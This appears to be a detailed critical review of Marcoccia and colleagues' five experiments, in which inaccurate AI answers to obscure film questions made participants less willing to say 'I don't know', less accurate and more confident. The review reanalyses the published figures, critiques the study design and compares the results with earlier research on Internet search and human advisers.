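Judgment suspension measures only part of how advice affects people. For example, suppose three participants see an AI reply that wrongly identifies Asenath's pet cat as a monkey. Ana would have written "I don't know" but copies "monkey". Ben would have written "cat" but also copies "monkey". Carla would have written "I don't know" but guesses "dog" because the reply got her thinking about animals. The advice reduces suspension for Ana and Carla. It does the most obvious harm to Ben, who loses a correct answer, but his suspension score is the same as it would have been without advice.

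Researchers who measure switching would count Ben. They ask for an answer, show the advice, ask again and count how often people change to the AI's answer. If the experiment doesn't allow "I don't know", Ana and Carla must guess before they see any advice. Their guesses then look like opinions that the AI overturned, even though they had none. Asking for a first answer may also make people more attached to it.

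Weight on advice is a finer measure, used mostly for numerical estimates. It is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight someone gives to advice is the change in their estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that a film lasts 90 minutes, the AI says 120 and they settle on 110, the weight is 20/30, or two thirds. Researchers can adapt this measure to other tasks, as Zhang (2023) did in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* with 118 students, who answered multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects and could update their answers after receiving advice. But the formula has no value for someone who starts or finishes with "I don't know". It also fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero.

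Researchers can measure agreement with wrong advice without collecting a first answer. They count how often people's answers match the AI's incorrect ones, which would include both Ana and Ben but not Carla. The count doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben, so it doesn't show whether the advice replaced an "I don't know" or a correct answer. Some matches are also coincidences. A person may think of a grey turtle without any help, so researchers need to know how often people without advice give the same answer.

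For longer responses, researchers can measure reliance by how similar the wording is to the AI's advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) used this measure on event plans that participants wrote. The measure works less well for film questions, where the whole answer may be "grey", and it misses people who take an idea from the advice and put it in their own words.

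Marcoccia and colleagues report suspension, correctness, confidence and requests for advice, but not how often answers matched the reply a participant saw. In IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro says that participants' behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". A fall in suspension alone can't establish this, because suspension falls whether participants copy the advice, as Ana does, or guess, as Carla does. Counting matching answers would be a more direct test, if the data record which reply each participant saw.

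An experiment could capture all of these changes by letting people answer "I don't know" both before and after they see the advice. Researchers could then distinguish people who move from "I don't know" to the AI's answer from those who move to their own guess. They could also identify people who first give an answer, see that the AI disagrees and change to "I don't know". Advice that led many people to do this would increase judgment suspension, but measures of switching and agreement would not detect the increase.

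## Five experiments on AI advice and saying "I don't know"

In the five film experiments, people without AI advice declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People with advice declined between 1% and 8%. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited all 3,132 participants on Prolific and kept anyone who had taken part in one experiment out of the later ones. They call the experiments Studies 1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for every study except 1b, which they left out because it is almost identical to 1a.

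### Six questions and a model that got them wrong

Every participant in every experiment got the same six questions. They were about the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, the animal on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers wanted questions that people would find hard and that would lead a language model to invent an answer. That way, if participants said "I don't know" less often with AI advice, the reason could not be that they were sensibly relying on a good tool.

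The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash because it was easy to embed in Qualtrics, their survey software. Participants never saw the model's name.

The stored replies are a sentence or two long and often include supporting details that are also wrong. In one, the grey turtle comes from the original novel. In another, Asenath's pet is a female capuchin monkey, and in a third, Monica Bellucci plays Monica, a part actually played by Paola Cortellesi. Only two of the 18 stored replies would match the answer key if participants shortened them to a word or two. One is the green turtle, and the other describes the uniforms as white with dark blue trim (the key accepts "white"). A participant could also get credit by shortening "a small, older-model Fiat 500" to "an old car", but that would take some luck.

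Newer systems do much better. The researchers' supplement includes replies that ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave on 9 July 2026, under a heading about leading models hallucinating. But by the researchers' answer key, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five of the six questions right and missed only Monica's vehicle. Claude was clearly right on three. Its answers on the turtle's colour (purple) and Monica's vehicle (the wrong model of Toyota) were incorrect. It answered the question about the pirate ship's figurehead by noting that the figurehead changes from one Asterix album to the next, which is a fair comment, since the key accepts a monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird.

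These are single replies, so they are weak evidence of how often each model is right. Still, someone who asked a current assistant the six questions at home would probably have got mostly good answers. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they will encounter it. All the studies after 1a used stored replies, so other researchers can repeat them with the same wrong answers even when current models no longer give those answers.

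### Suspension in each study

The table gives the average share of the six questions that participants declined to answer.

| Study | Participants | How advice arrived | Stakes | Without AI | With AI | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | 29.3 |
| 1b | 310 | On request, stored | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | 41.0 |
| 2 | 812 | On request, stored | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 15.9 |
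| 2 | (same) | On request, stored | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 19.3 |
| 3 | 843 | On request, stored | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 30.0 |
| 3 | (same) | On request, stored | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 32.9 |
| 4 | 853 | Automatic, stored | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 33.3 |
| 4 | (same) | Automatic, stored | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 32.2 |

In Study 1a, participants with access to AI could submit each question to the model through Qualtrics, which added an instruction to answer briefly and displayed the reply. Participants then typed their own answer. Those in the baseline condition declined to answer about two of the six questions on average, while those with access declined 0.4. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation almost every time. The difference they found was more than eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

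In Study 1b, the researchers replaced live queries to the language model with replies recorded during Study 1a, because live queries can be slow or fail when many people use the model at once. Everyone who asked for advice saw one of three recorded replies, drawn at random. Suspension with AI access dropped from 6% in Study 1a to 3%. Failed queries could account for that difference, since a participant in Study 1a who asked for help and got none was in much the same position as someone in the baseline condition. The baseline rate rose from 36% to 44%. This may be because Study 1b was the first to admit only people based in the United States, few of whom are likely to have seen the Italian comedy, but the researchers could not test this explanation.

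Study 2 added financial stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, with or without access to AI and with or without stakes. Participants in the groups with stakes gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. After each question, all participants rated how confident they were about their answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

The baseline rate of suspension in Study 2 was 17%, roughly half the rate in Studies 1a, 3 and 4, perhaps because the ratings encouraged guessing. The wording of the rating question alone might do that, since it presupposes an answer, which someone who has just typed "I don't know" doesn't have. Because the baseline was so low, Study 2 has the smallest fall in percentage points, but the fall as a proportion of the baseline is in line with the other studies. Without stakes, AI advice removed 92% of suspension in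 Study 2 and between 82% and 97% in the others.

Study 3 repeated Study 2 without the confidence ratings. Participants with stakes also saw a reminder of the payment rule on every question, because participants in Study 2 had read it only once, before they started. The baseline rate without stakes rose to 32%.

In Study 4, one of the stored replies appeared automatically beside each question, so participants no longer chose whether to see the advice. Without stakes, the roughly 200 people who saw this advice suspended judgment in only about 15 of about 1,250 responses. A baseline group of similar size did so about 430 times.

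Automatic display made so little difference to suspension partly because most people had asked for the advice anyway. The researchers' phrase "mere access" may suggest that people stop saying "I don't know" once they know an AI system is available, even if they never consult it. None of the five studies tests this, because they compare people who had access, and mostly read the model's answers, with people who had none. Study 1a may contain a small accidental test in its failed queries, if the data record them, because those participants had access to an AI system but got no answer.

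Dropout could also have affected the results. The researchers analysed only complete responses, so the two conditions would no longer be comparable if answering six obscure questions without help had driven away a certain kind of baseline participant. Across Studies 2 to 4, 1,278 people with AI advice and 1,230 without it completed the questions and entered the analysis. An imbalance that small would be very hard to reconcile with dropout causing differences of 16 to 33 points.

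### Stakes and the prediction that failed

The main preregistered hypothesis of Studies 2 to 4 was that stakes would affect suspension less when AI advice was available. This is a natural hypothesis because money should make people attend to their doubts, but someone who has handed the question over to an AI system may no longer be considering those doubts.

To test it, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

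suspension = a + b·AI + c·stakes + d·(AI × stakes).

"AI" is 1 for participants with AI advice and 0 for the others, and "stakes" is coded the same way. In Study 3, the suspension rate with neither advice nor stakes was 0.317 (a). Advice lowered that rate by 0.300 when there were no stakes (b = −0.300), and stakes raised it by 0.089 when there was no advice (c = 0.089). Advice also reduced the effect of stakes by 0.028 (d = −0.028), so stakes raised suspension by about 6 percentage points among people with advice and 9 among people without it.

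The hypothesis required d to be clearly negative. It was −3.4 percentage points in Study 2, −2.8 in Study 3 and +1.2 in Study 4, and chance could easily produce differences from zero of this size (p = .31, .51 and .78). Marcoccia and colleagues report that the data did not support their prediction.

A second hypothesis, that stakes would raise suspension among people without AI advice, had slightly more support. The rate rose by 4 points in Study 2, 9 in Study 3 and 5 in Study 4, but only the increase in Study 3 was statistically significant. Among people with advice, stakes made almost no difference in Study 2 (0.4 points) but raised suspension by 6 points in each of the other two studies, both times significantly. Studies 3 and 4 may differ from Study 2 because they included reminders on every question, but they also had no ratings, so the difference can't be attributed to the reminders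 alone.

Study 4 helps to explain why the money raised suspension. In Study 3, higher stakes could have raised it merely by leading people to ask for less advice, which would have left more of them in the same position as the baseline group. In Study 4, everyone in the AI condition had the advice on the screen, and higher stakes raised suspension by just as much. Some people must therefore have been shown a wrong answer and said "I don't know" anyway.

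Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their capacity to do so, since money partly corrects the problem. Financial stakes did increase suspension among people with advice, at least in Studies 3 and 4, but the gap between people with and without advice stayed about the same, going from 30 points to 33 in Study 3 and from 33 to 32 in Study 4. Stakes seem to have made both groups a little more cautious.

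The result is different when the effect of stakes is measured as a ratio. Stakes multiplied suspension by more than four in Study 3 and by almost six in Study 4 among people with AI advice, compared with 1.3 and 1.1 among people without it. By this measure, stakes had a larger effect with advice, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Neither scale is the correct one, but the prediction fails on both.

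The samples were too small for three failures in a row to be good evidence that AI advice leaves the effect of stakes unchanged. The researchers chose a sample size that would detect a conventionally "small" interaction. At the size of Study 3, such an interaction is about 4.1 times its standard error, and the standard error of d was 4.2 points, so "small" here means about 17 points. But stakes raised suspension by only 9 points among people without advice. If AI advice had eliminated that effect, d would have been −9 points, and Study 3 would have had little more than an even chance of detecting it. In Studies 2 and 4, where the effect of stakes was even smaller, the chance would have been about one in five.

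The precision-weighted average of the three estimates of d is about −2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to +2. Without advice, higher stakes raised suspension by 5 or 6 points on average, so AI advice could have halved that effect or left it unchanged. The significant increases among people with advice in Studies 3 and 4 are better evidence, and they show that advice did not eliminate the effect of stakes in those studies.

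### How the press reported the figures

Several news reports combined numbers from different studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, published in July 2026, reports that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, which is right for Study 1b. It then reports that monetary incentives raised the rate from 3% to 8%, still well below the 44% baseline. But Study 1b had no stakes. The 8% comes from Study 3, in which participants without AI declined 41% of the questions when they had stakes and 32% when they had none.

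The correct comparison is 41% with 8%, so the numerical error is small. The larger problem is that a single baseline of 44% hides how stakes affected people without AI. The article would lead readers to think that money narrowed the gap a little, but in Study 3 suspension rose both with and without AI, and the gap stayed about as wide as before.

*Cuando la IA se equivoca, nosotros seguimos confiando*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives the same sequence of 44%, 3% and 8%, and treats 44% as the share of participants who admitted that they didn't know. It is the average share of questions on which participants said they didn't know. An average of 44% could mean that everyone declined two or three of the six questions, or that 44% of people declined all six and the rest answered everything. IBM avoided both mistakes by reporting Studies 1a and 1b separately and in terms of questions.

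The work does not seem to have passed peer review yet. HuffPost Greece's *Πόσο δύσκολο είναι να πούμε απλά «δεν ξέρω» στην εποχή της AI;* still described it as a preprint in September 2026, and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article online by early November, mentions no journal. There is no sign so far of a revised version, a replication by another team or a detailed published critique, though critical forum comments would be easy to miss. Study 1b is a replication, but the same researchers ran it with the same questions.

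One table of Study 2 results has two small errors. Its notes give 831 participants, the number before the researchers removed 19 duplicates, but its statistics match the 812 they analysed. It also gives a p-value of .253 for a t statistic of 1.43, when the p-value should be about .15. Neither error affects the fall in suspension, which is many times larger than its standard error in every study.

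### Objections to the design

The experiments compare people who received an AI system's answer with people who received no answer. No group received the same wrong answers from another source. If people had seen "grey" as the reply of a previous participant, or as a line on a film website, they might have stopped saying "I don't know" just as readily. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people usually gave a human adviser's opinion too little weight. But comparing different experiments with different tasks can't settle how much of the fall is due to AI. A third group that received the stored replies under a human name would be easy to add.

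There was also no condition with reliable advice, and the researchers say it is untested whether suspension falls as far when the AI is usually right. It probably would for a participant who knows nothing about the film, because she can't tell a right reply from a wrong one, and the published procedure mentions no feedback she could learn from over the six questions. The existing data may allow a rough check. About a third of the people who saw advice about the turtle got the reply "green", by chance, and the others got grey or yellow. If all three groups suspended judgment equally often on that question, that would suggest that the accuracy of a reply makes little difference to whether people decline to answer.

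A condition with reliable advice would be more informative if participants knew how reliable it was. The researchers could tell one group that the model gets nine in ten such questions right and another that it gets only one in ten right. People who respond to evidence should say "I don't know" much more often in the second group. If they didn't, it would be a stronger sign of lost judgment than anything in the present studies, because these participants would have been warned that the advice was usually wrong.

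Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that all five experiments used one kind of question, about films. They see no reason for the effect to be limited to films, because their proposed mechanism depends on a fluent answer being available, whatever the subject. They add that the effect held for both widely seen and obscure films. This last finding is useful evidence, but their argument about other subjects is less useful because it assumes a mechanism that the experiments did not establish.

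The subject of the questions might matter. A wrong answer about the colour of a cartoon turtle has no real consequences, and few people have convictions about it. Someone with a question about her own medication might be slower to accept a stranger's answer, or quicker if she is worried enough to want one. Also, people who doubt the AI's answer about a visual detail have only their memory of the film to rely on, whereas they could check its answer to an arithmetic problem on paper.

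Repetition across studies doesn't answer this objection because every study, despite the large sample of people, used the same six questions. The fall of 16 to 41 points is therefore an estimate for these questions. Another set could produce a considerably smaller or larger fall, even with the same people and the same model.

The researchers call the stakes modest. A participant who answered every question could gain or lose at most $0.60, which is more than the basic payment of £0.30 (about $0.40) but still very little money. It is unknown whether larger stakes, or a threat to a person's reputation, would bring suspension closer to the baseline.

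Multiplying the amounts might have little effect, because the confidence threshold that earns the most stays at 50% as long as gains and losses are equal. Someone who still trusts the AI would have no reason to decline. A penalty much larger than the reward, like the one Koriat and Goldsmith used, would better test how firmly people hold on to the AI's answers.

The hardest objection to answer is that participants may reasonably have thought their task was to report the best answer available. The researchers asked them to answer the questions where possible. In the AI condition, they also supplied a tool for getting answers, and in Study 4 they put an answer next to every question. A participant might have passed that answer on as an office worker would pass on a phone number she had been asked to look up, without meaning "grey" as a claim about her own knowledge. She would have stopped saying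 "I don't know" because she was answering "What can you find out?" instead of "What do you know?", and her standards for claiming to know something might not have changed.

The studies with stakes partly answer this objection. Participants were told explicitly that a wrong answer would lose money and that declining would not, so nobody could think the researchers wanted an answer no matter what. Suspension still stayed at 8% or less among people with advice. But people who think their task is to report the best available answer will still do so under these rules, as long as they believe the AI is right more often than not. The confidence ratings in Study 2 don't settle the matter either. People with advice gave much higher ratings, but someone asked how confident she is in "grey" may be rating the AI that gave her that answer.

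To separate the two explanations, an experiment could tell half the participants with AI advice to answer only if they themselves believe the answer, and the other half to submit the best answer they can find. If suspension in the first group rose back toward its level without AI advice, much of the original effect would come from how people understood the task. If it stayed near 2%, that would considerably strengthen the researchers' explanation that an available answer makes people feel they know enough.

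## Accuracy, confidence and earnings in the five experiments

When no money was at stake, people with AI advice answered nearly all of the film questions, mostly incorrectly. Marcoccia and colleagues report correct answers for Studies 2, 3 and 4. In the pooled groups without stakes, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

These figures count all six questions, so an "I don't know" lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. Koriat and Goldsmith also scored people on only the answers they gave, which matters more to anyone who has to rely on those answers. The last two columns of the table give this second score, calculated from the published rates by dividing the share of questions answered correctly by the share answered at all.

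| Study | Stakes | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI | Right among answers given, no AI | Right among answers given, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 27.6% | 10.0% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 33.4% | 17.3% | 42% | 18% |
| 3 | No | 27.8% | 10.5% | 41% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 26.9% | 16.0% | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 27.1% | 7.2% | 41% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 27.1% | 14.3% | 45% | 15% |

The researchers report that people with AI were correct about a third as often as people without it. This is true as a share of all questions. Among only the questions people answered without stakes, roughly 38% of answers were right without AI and 9% with it, so people with AI were right closer to a quarter as often.

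The 27.5% and 9.2% figures come only from the groups with no money at stake, although IBM describes them as results across the experimental conditions. When money was at stake, people with AI got 50% to 60% as many questions right as people without it.

### Where the extra wrong answers came from

Study 4 is the easiest to work through because everyone in its AI groups saw the advice. The figures below are for the groups without stakes. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of correct answers and suspensions.

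| Per 100 questions | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.1 | 7.2 | −19.9 |
| Suspended | 34.5 | 1.2 | −33.3 |
| Wrong | 38.4 | 91.6 | +53.2 |

AI advice led to about 53 more wrong answers per 100 questions, with 33 fewer suspensions and 20 fewer correct answers. Counting only the lost correct answers would therefore have missed more than half of the increase in errors. The same calculation gives 47 more wrong answers in Study 3 and 34 in Study 2, where people without AI suspended judgment less often.

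These are net changes between two groups of people, so they don't show how the advice affected any individual. A net loss of 20 correct answers could mean that people lost 20 and gained none, or equally that they lost 25 and gained 5. For instance, some people who didn't know the turtle's color might have answered correctly because of advice that it was green.

The Next Web nevertheless reports that some participants who would have answered correctly asked the AI and became wrong. This is a fair inference about "some" participants. Random assignment made the two groups alike, so if the advice had left every correct answer alone, people with advice would have got at least 27% of questions right, but they got 7%. So on at least 20% of questions, someone who would have been right without the advice was not right with it. Marcoccia and colleagues make the same argument. These participants can't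 be identified, because each person answered under only one condition.

People without advice suspended judgment on 34.5 questions in 100. People with advice either suspended judgment or answered correctly on only 8.4 in 100. Even if all 8.4 were among the 34.5 questions that drew suspensions without advice, the remaining 26 or so of those questions must have drawn wrong answers with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues say that people gave up answers they knew or could have reached. But many of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because the answer key accepts answers as easy to guess as "green" for the turtle, "a car" for Monica's vehicle, and either "red" or "white" for the uniforms. Someone who had seen none of the six films could get three questions right with ordinary guesses, and people without AI averaged only 1.6 correct answers. If the advice led such a person to replace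 "a car" with "Fiat 500", she lost a correct answer that she had only guessed.

### What copying alone would score

Participants in Study 4 who copied the advice on every question would have got 1 in 18 right, or 5.6%, if the green turtle was the only one of the 18 stored replies to earn credit.

Copying the AI's answers would score 1 in 18 (5.6%), or 2 in 18 (11.1%) if the coders also accepted the half-right reply about white uniforms with dark blue trim. People without stakes scored 7.2% in Study 4, which is between these two figures.

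In Studies 2 and 3, participants without stakes went without the advice on 9% and 12% of the questions. If they had done as well on those questions as people without AI and copied the advice on the rest, they would have scored roughly 8 to 13%. They actually scored 10.0% and 10.5%.

The benchmark depends on how the coders treated a few borderline answers. In one reply, Agatha has two braids wrapped into buns at the sides of her head, but the key requires a braid that goes around the head, so a coder might have accepted or rejected a participant's "braids". The vehicle question could matter more, because copying could have scored as much as 28% if everybody had shortened its stored replies to "a car". The low scores suggest that few people did. The individual responses, which the researchers list as publicly available, should show how the coders scored these cases.

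A score near the benchmark is consistent with widespread copying but doesn't prove it. People could also score this low if the advice led them to abandon a good guess for a bad one of their own. The turtle question allows a better test. The survey chose the reply at random, so people who saw "green" should otherwise resemble those who saw "grey". If 80% of the first group and 15% of the second wrote "green", the reply would have determined the answer of at least 65% of participants. This comparison would need no answer key and no assumption about what people knew.

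### What the stakes changed

Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones raised the accuracy of people with AI by 7 percentage points in Study 2, 6 in Study 3 and 7 in Study 4, all statistically significant increases. These gains were about 30% to 40% of the difference AI had made to accuracy when nothing was at stake.

Among people without AI, stakes raised the score by 6 points in Study 2 but made no difference in Studies 3 and 4. In those last two studies, stakes therefore improved accuracy significantly more for people with AI. One sentence in the paper's account of Study 4 states the reverse, but the direction is clear from the numbers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not preregister these accuracy analyses, so the results deserve less weight than a confirmed prediction would, although it is encouraging that the same pattern appeared in two separate samples.

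In Study 4, financial stakes reduced the wrong answers of people with AI advice from about 92 to 79 per 100 questions. That works out to roughly 7 more correct answers and 6 more "I don't know" responses. The split was similar in Study 3, but in Study 2 nearly all of the improvement came from more correct answers. Counting only "I don't know" responses would therefore understate the effect of the stakes.

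Having money at stake also made people request less advice. Out of six questions, the average number on which they requested advice fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Even with stakes, people asked for advice on at least three quarters of the questions on average.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people scored better because they relied less on the advice. Fewer requests alone would probably not explain the whole gain. In Study 2, people made about 8 fewer requests per 100 questions. If they answered those 8 questions as well as people without AI did, they would gain only about 2 correct answers per 100, but they gained 7. The same calculation for Study 3 also gives about 2, but the gain was nearly 6. Fewer requests could explain more of the gain if people mainly skipped the advice on questions they could already answer, which seems likely.

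In Study 4, scores rose by just as much even though nobody could avoid seeing the advice. People must sometimes have seen wrong advice and still answered correctly.

They might have done so by looking the answer up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But participants without AI had the same financial reason to search, and stakes did not improve their scores in Studies 3 and 4. More likely, the money made some people with advice trust an answer of their own that they would otherwise have dropped. This fits the researchers' view that AI affects people's willingness to use their judgment but not their ability to do so. Still, most of the lost accuracy did not return, and with stakes this small it's hard to say whether those participants lacked the motivation to question the advice or had no better answer.

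### Earnings

The published rates are enough to calculate what people in the groups with stakes earned on average, at 10 cents gained for a right answer and 10 cents lost for a wrong one. In Study 2, participants without AI got 33.4% of the questions right and 45.5% wrong. Their average earnings per question were

10 × (0.334 − 0.455) = −1.2 cents.

Participants with AI got 17.3% right and 80.9% wrong, and so

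10 × (0.173 − 0.809) = −6.4 cents.

Both the wrong-answer rates and the earnings in this table are arithmetic.

| Study | AI advice | Correct | Suspended | Wrong | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 33.4% | 21.1% | 45.5% | −1.21 cents |
| 2 | Yes | 17.3% | 1.8% | 80.9% | −6.36 cents |
| 3 | No | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% | −0.55 cents |
| 3 | Yes | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% | −6.02 cents |
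| 4 | No | 27.1% | 39.3% | 33.6% | −0.65 cents |
| 4 | Yes | 14.3% | 7.1% | 78.6% | −6.43 cents |

Every group would have earned more by leaving all six questions blank. The average participant with AI in Study 2 lost about 38 cents over the six questions, nearly as much as the participation payment. Access to the advice cost people 5 to 6 cents a question in each study.

People answered too often even without AI. They needed to be right half the time to break even, but only 42% to 45% of the answers they gave were right, depending on the study. That is an average, so their least promising answers must have had even worse odds. Koriat and Goldsmith's students also lost as much for a wrong answer as they gained for a right one, but they got 76% of their volunteered answers right in the recall test.

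People without AI came close to breaking even in Studies 3 and 4, partly because they declined about 40% of the questions. Those in Study 2 declined only 21% and lost about twice as much. They answered more questions, so they got more right but also many more wrong.

Ten cents may not have been worth much thought. Some participants may have been happy to risk it because they enjoyed trying to answer or being right about a film, which the payment rule doesn't account for. That could explain why people without AI lost about a cent per question, but not why access to advice made the loss at least five times as large, because both groups faced the same rule and could enjoy the same quiz.

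### Confidence

In Study 2, the rating question was "How confident are you about your answer?" The table gives the average ratings out of 100.

| Study 2 | Confidence, no AI | Confidence, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Stakes | 37.7 | 73.5 |

The paper's abstract says that confidence nearly doubled, which fits the groups with stakes. Its discussion says that confidence was about two and a half times as high, which is right for the groups without stakes. The Next Web's headline says that people were twice as confident and three times less accurate, but accuracy fell threefold only in the groups without stakes, where confidence rose by a factor of 2.6.

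Differences in how often the groups suspended judgment could distort their average confidence ratings. Participants rated their confidence after every question, including the ones they declined to answer. People without AI wrote "I don't know" much more often, and they probably gave low ratings when they did. They may have been just as confident as people with AI about the questions they did answer.

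They were not. Suppose people without AI rated every suspended response at zero, which is the assumption that raises the average for their answers the most. They answered 82.7% of the questions when there were no stakes, so their average for those questions would be

29.6 / 0.827 = 35.8.

Even if people with AI rated every suspended response at 100, their average rating for answered questions must be at least 75.6, which leaves a gap of about 40 points. Differences in how often people suspended judgment can therefore explain no more than 7 points of the original 46-point gap.

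Some participants may not have rated their confidence when they suspended judgment. Thirteen people have no confidence score, and the published statistics imply that all of them were in the groups without AI. If they left the ratings blank because they had no answer to rate, others may have done the same on individual questions. The average for answered questions would then be closer to 30 than to 36, and the gap would be larger.

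Without AI and without stakes, people's confidence was close to their accuracy. Their average confidence rating was at most 36, and 33% of their answers were right. With AI, the average rating was about 76, and 10% of answers were right. The question doesn't mention probability, so a rating of 76 need not mean "a 76% chance of being right". But both groups used the same scale, and people with AI were much more confident even though far fewer of their answers were right.

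Reported confidence also followed accuracy more closely among people without AI when the monetary stakes changed. Stakes raised their confidence by 8 points and their score by 6. Among people with AI, the score rose by 7 points while confidence fell by 2, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Other research supports the idea that advice makes people more confident. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people planned events such as a camping trip or a team retreat, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after writing each plan. In the first experiment, 200 participants chose whether to see AI advice. Those who chose to see it started out less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI, so comparing the two groups would not show the effect of the advice. The second experiment randomly assigned 300 participants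 to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves.

The researchers removed an important step from each AI plan. Participants who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step, even though the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus.

Planning a party is quite different from naming the colour of a turtle, and participants in that research couldn't score a point for saying they didn't know. But the researchers asked separately about participants' confidence in themselves and in the AI. Study 2 did not, so its high ratings may reflect confidence in the AI alone.

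### Higher confidence or a lower threshold

Higher confidence could have reduced suspension without the lower threshold that Marcoccia and colleagues suggest.

This invented example roughly reproduces the averages in Study 2. Without AI, a participant rates her confidence in her best answers to the six questions at 5, 15, 25, 30, 45 and 58, an average of about 30. If her answer threshold is 10, she withholds the first answer and gives the other five, so she suspends judgment on 17% of the questions.

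With AI, her ratings are 60, 70, 75, 80, 82 and 88, averaging about 76. Her threshold is still 10, but now she answers everything. She would also answer everything if the threshold had fallen to 5 or risen to 50. An observer who knew only her average confidence and that she never said "I don't know" could not tell whether her threshold had fallen, risen or stayed the same.

If AI advice lowered her threshold to zero without changing her confidence, she would again answer all six questions. Her average confidence over all six would stay at about 30, but her average for the questions she answers would fall from 35 to 30, because she would now also answer the question she was least sure of. Participants in Study 2, by contrast, became much more confident.

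The AI's reply must have added something to people's confidence beyond the effect of committing to an answer. Participants without AI answered about 83% of the questions and gave those answers an average confidence rating of no more than 36, so committing to an answer does not normally seem to make people anywhere near 76 points sure of it. This counts against one way that Marcoccia and colleagues' suggestion could still be right, in which a lower threshold leads people to answer and answering then makes them surer.

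Participants without AI also had little room to lower their thresholds, because they were already giving many answers in which they had little confidence. Even with stakes, their average confidence rating for the answers they gave was at most 48 (37.7 divided by the 78.9% they answered). If the ratings are read as probabilities, many of these answers fell below the 50% threshold that maximizes earnings.

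People with AI and stakes, by contrast, had an average rating of 73.5. Taken literally, that means they could expect to earn

10 × (0.735 − 0.265) = 4.7 cents

a question, although they in fact lost 6.4. Answering was the sensible choice for someone with that much confidence. The mistake was in the confidence, much as it was when Koriat and Goldsmith's students answered deceptive questions. A person with AI who resolved to answer only when at least 50% sure would have withheld few of the wrong answers.

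So higher confidence is enough to explain why people in Study 2 said "I don't know" less often, though they may also have lowered the confidence they required before answering. The ratings also don't rule out that people copied the advice without assessing it and felt sure of it only when asked to rate their confidence. Their scores, which were close to the copying benchmark, would fit that explanation too. But stakes led people to request less advice and override it more often, so at least some of them were assessing the advice.

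All of this depends on one experiment, Study 2, which is unusual because people without AI suspended judgment only about half as often as in Studies 3 and 4. Participants in the later studies started with a higher threshold for answering, so they had more room to lower it.

The existing data allow a rough test. Researchers could take the responses in Study 2 with a confidence rating below, say, 20 and compare how often people with and without AI suspended judgment. If both groups did so equally often, the threshold probably stayed the same. If people without AI mostly wrote "I don't know" at that level and people with AI mostly answered, the threshold probably fell. The test would be imprecise, because people with AI suspended judgment on only about 40 of roughly 2,500 questions and may seldom have given such low ratings. It would also rely on ratings that participants gave after responding.

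## Comparison with Internet search and human advisers

Every film experiment compared people who could get an AI system's answer with people who got no answer from anyone. A search engine or a well-informed friend might also have made people say "I don't know" less often. Psychologists studied both kinds of help long before chatbots existed, and one experiment on Internet access at first seems to contradict the film results.

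### Saying "I don't know" before looking it up

Ferguson, McLean and Risko published that experiment in 2015 as *Answers at your fingertips*. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* reports that about 100 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, and could say that they didn't know. For half of the experiment they had Internet access and had to look up any answer they said they didn't know. For the other half they had no access and, according to Risko in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, moved on to the next question if they didn't know the answer.

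People were about 5% more likely to say "I don't know" when they had access to the Internet. The university doesn't specify whether that means five percentage points or 5% of the original rate, but either is small compared with the falls of 16 to 41 points in the film experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*, confirms that people with access volunteered fewer answers. They also got fewer right overall, but the answers they gave were more accurate.

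Koriat and Goldsmith's students showed the same pattern when a larger penalty for wrong answers made them more cautious. With AI advice, participants in the film study instead gave more answers and got fewer right.

Internet access also changed people's feeling of knowing, their sense that they have the answer somewhere in memory. That accounted for some of the drop in volunteered answers, but not all of it. The remainder could come from a higher answer threshold, and the threshold formula shows why the Internet might raise it. The formula assumed that declining earns nothing. In the Waterloo experiment, declining led to finding out the answer. Let V be what finding out is worth to someone, minus the trouble of searching. Answering is then worthwhile only if

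pG − (1 − p)L > V,

which gives a threshold of

p > (L + V) / (G + L).

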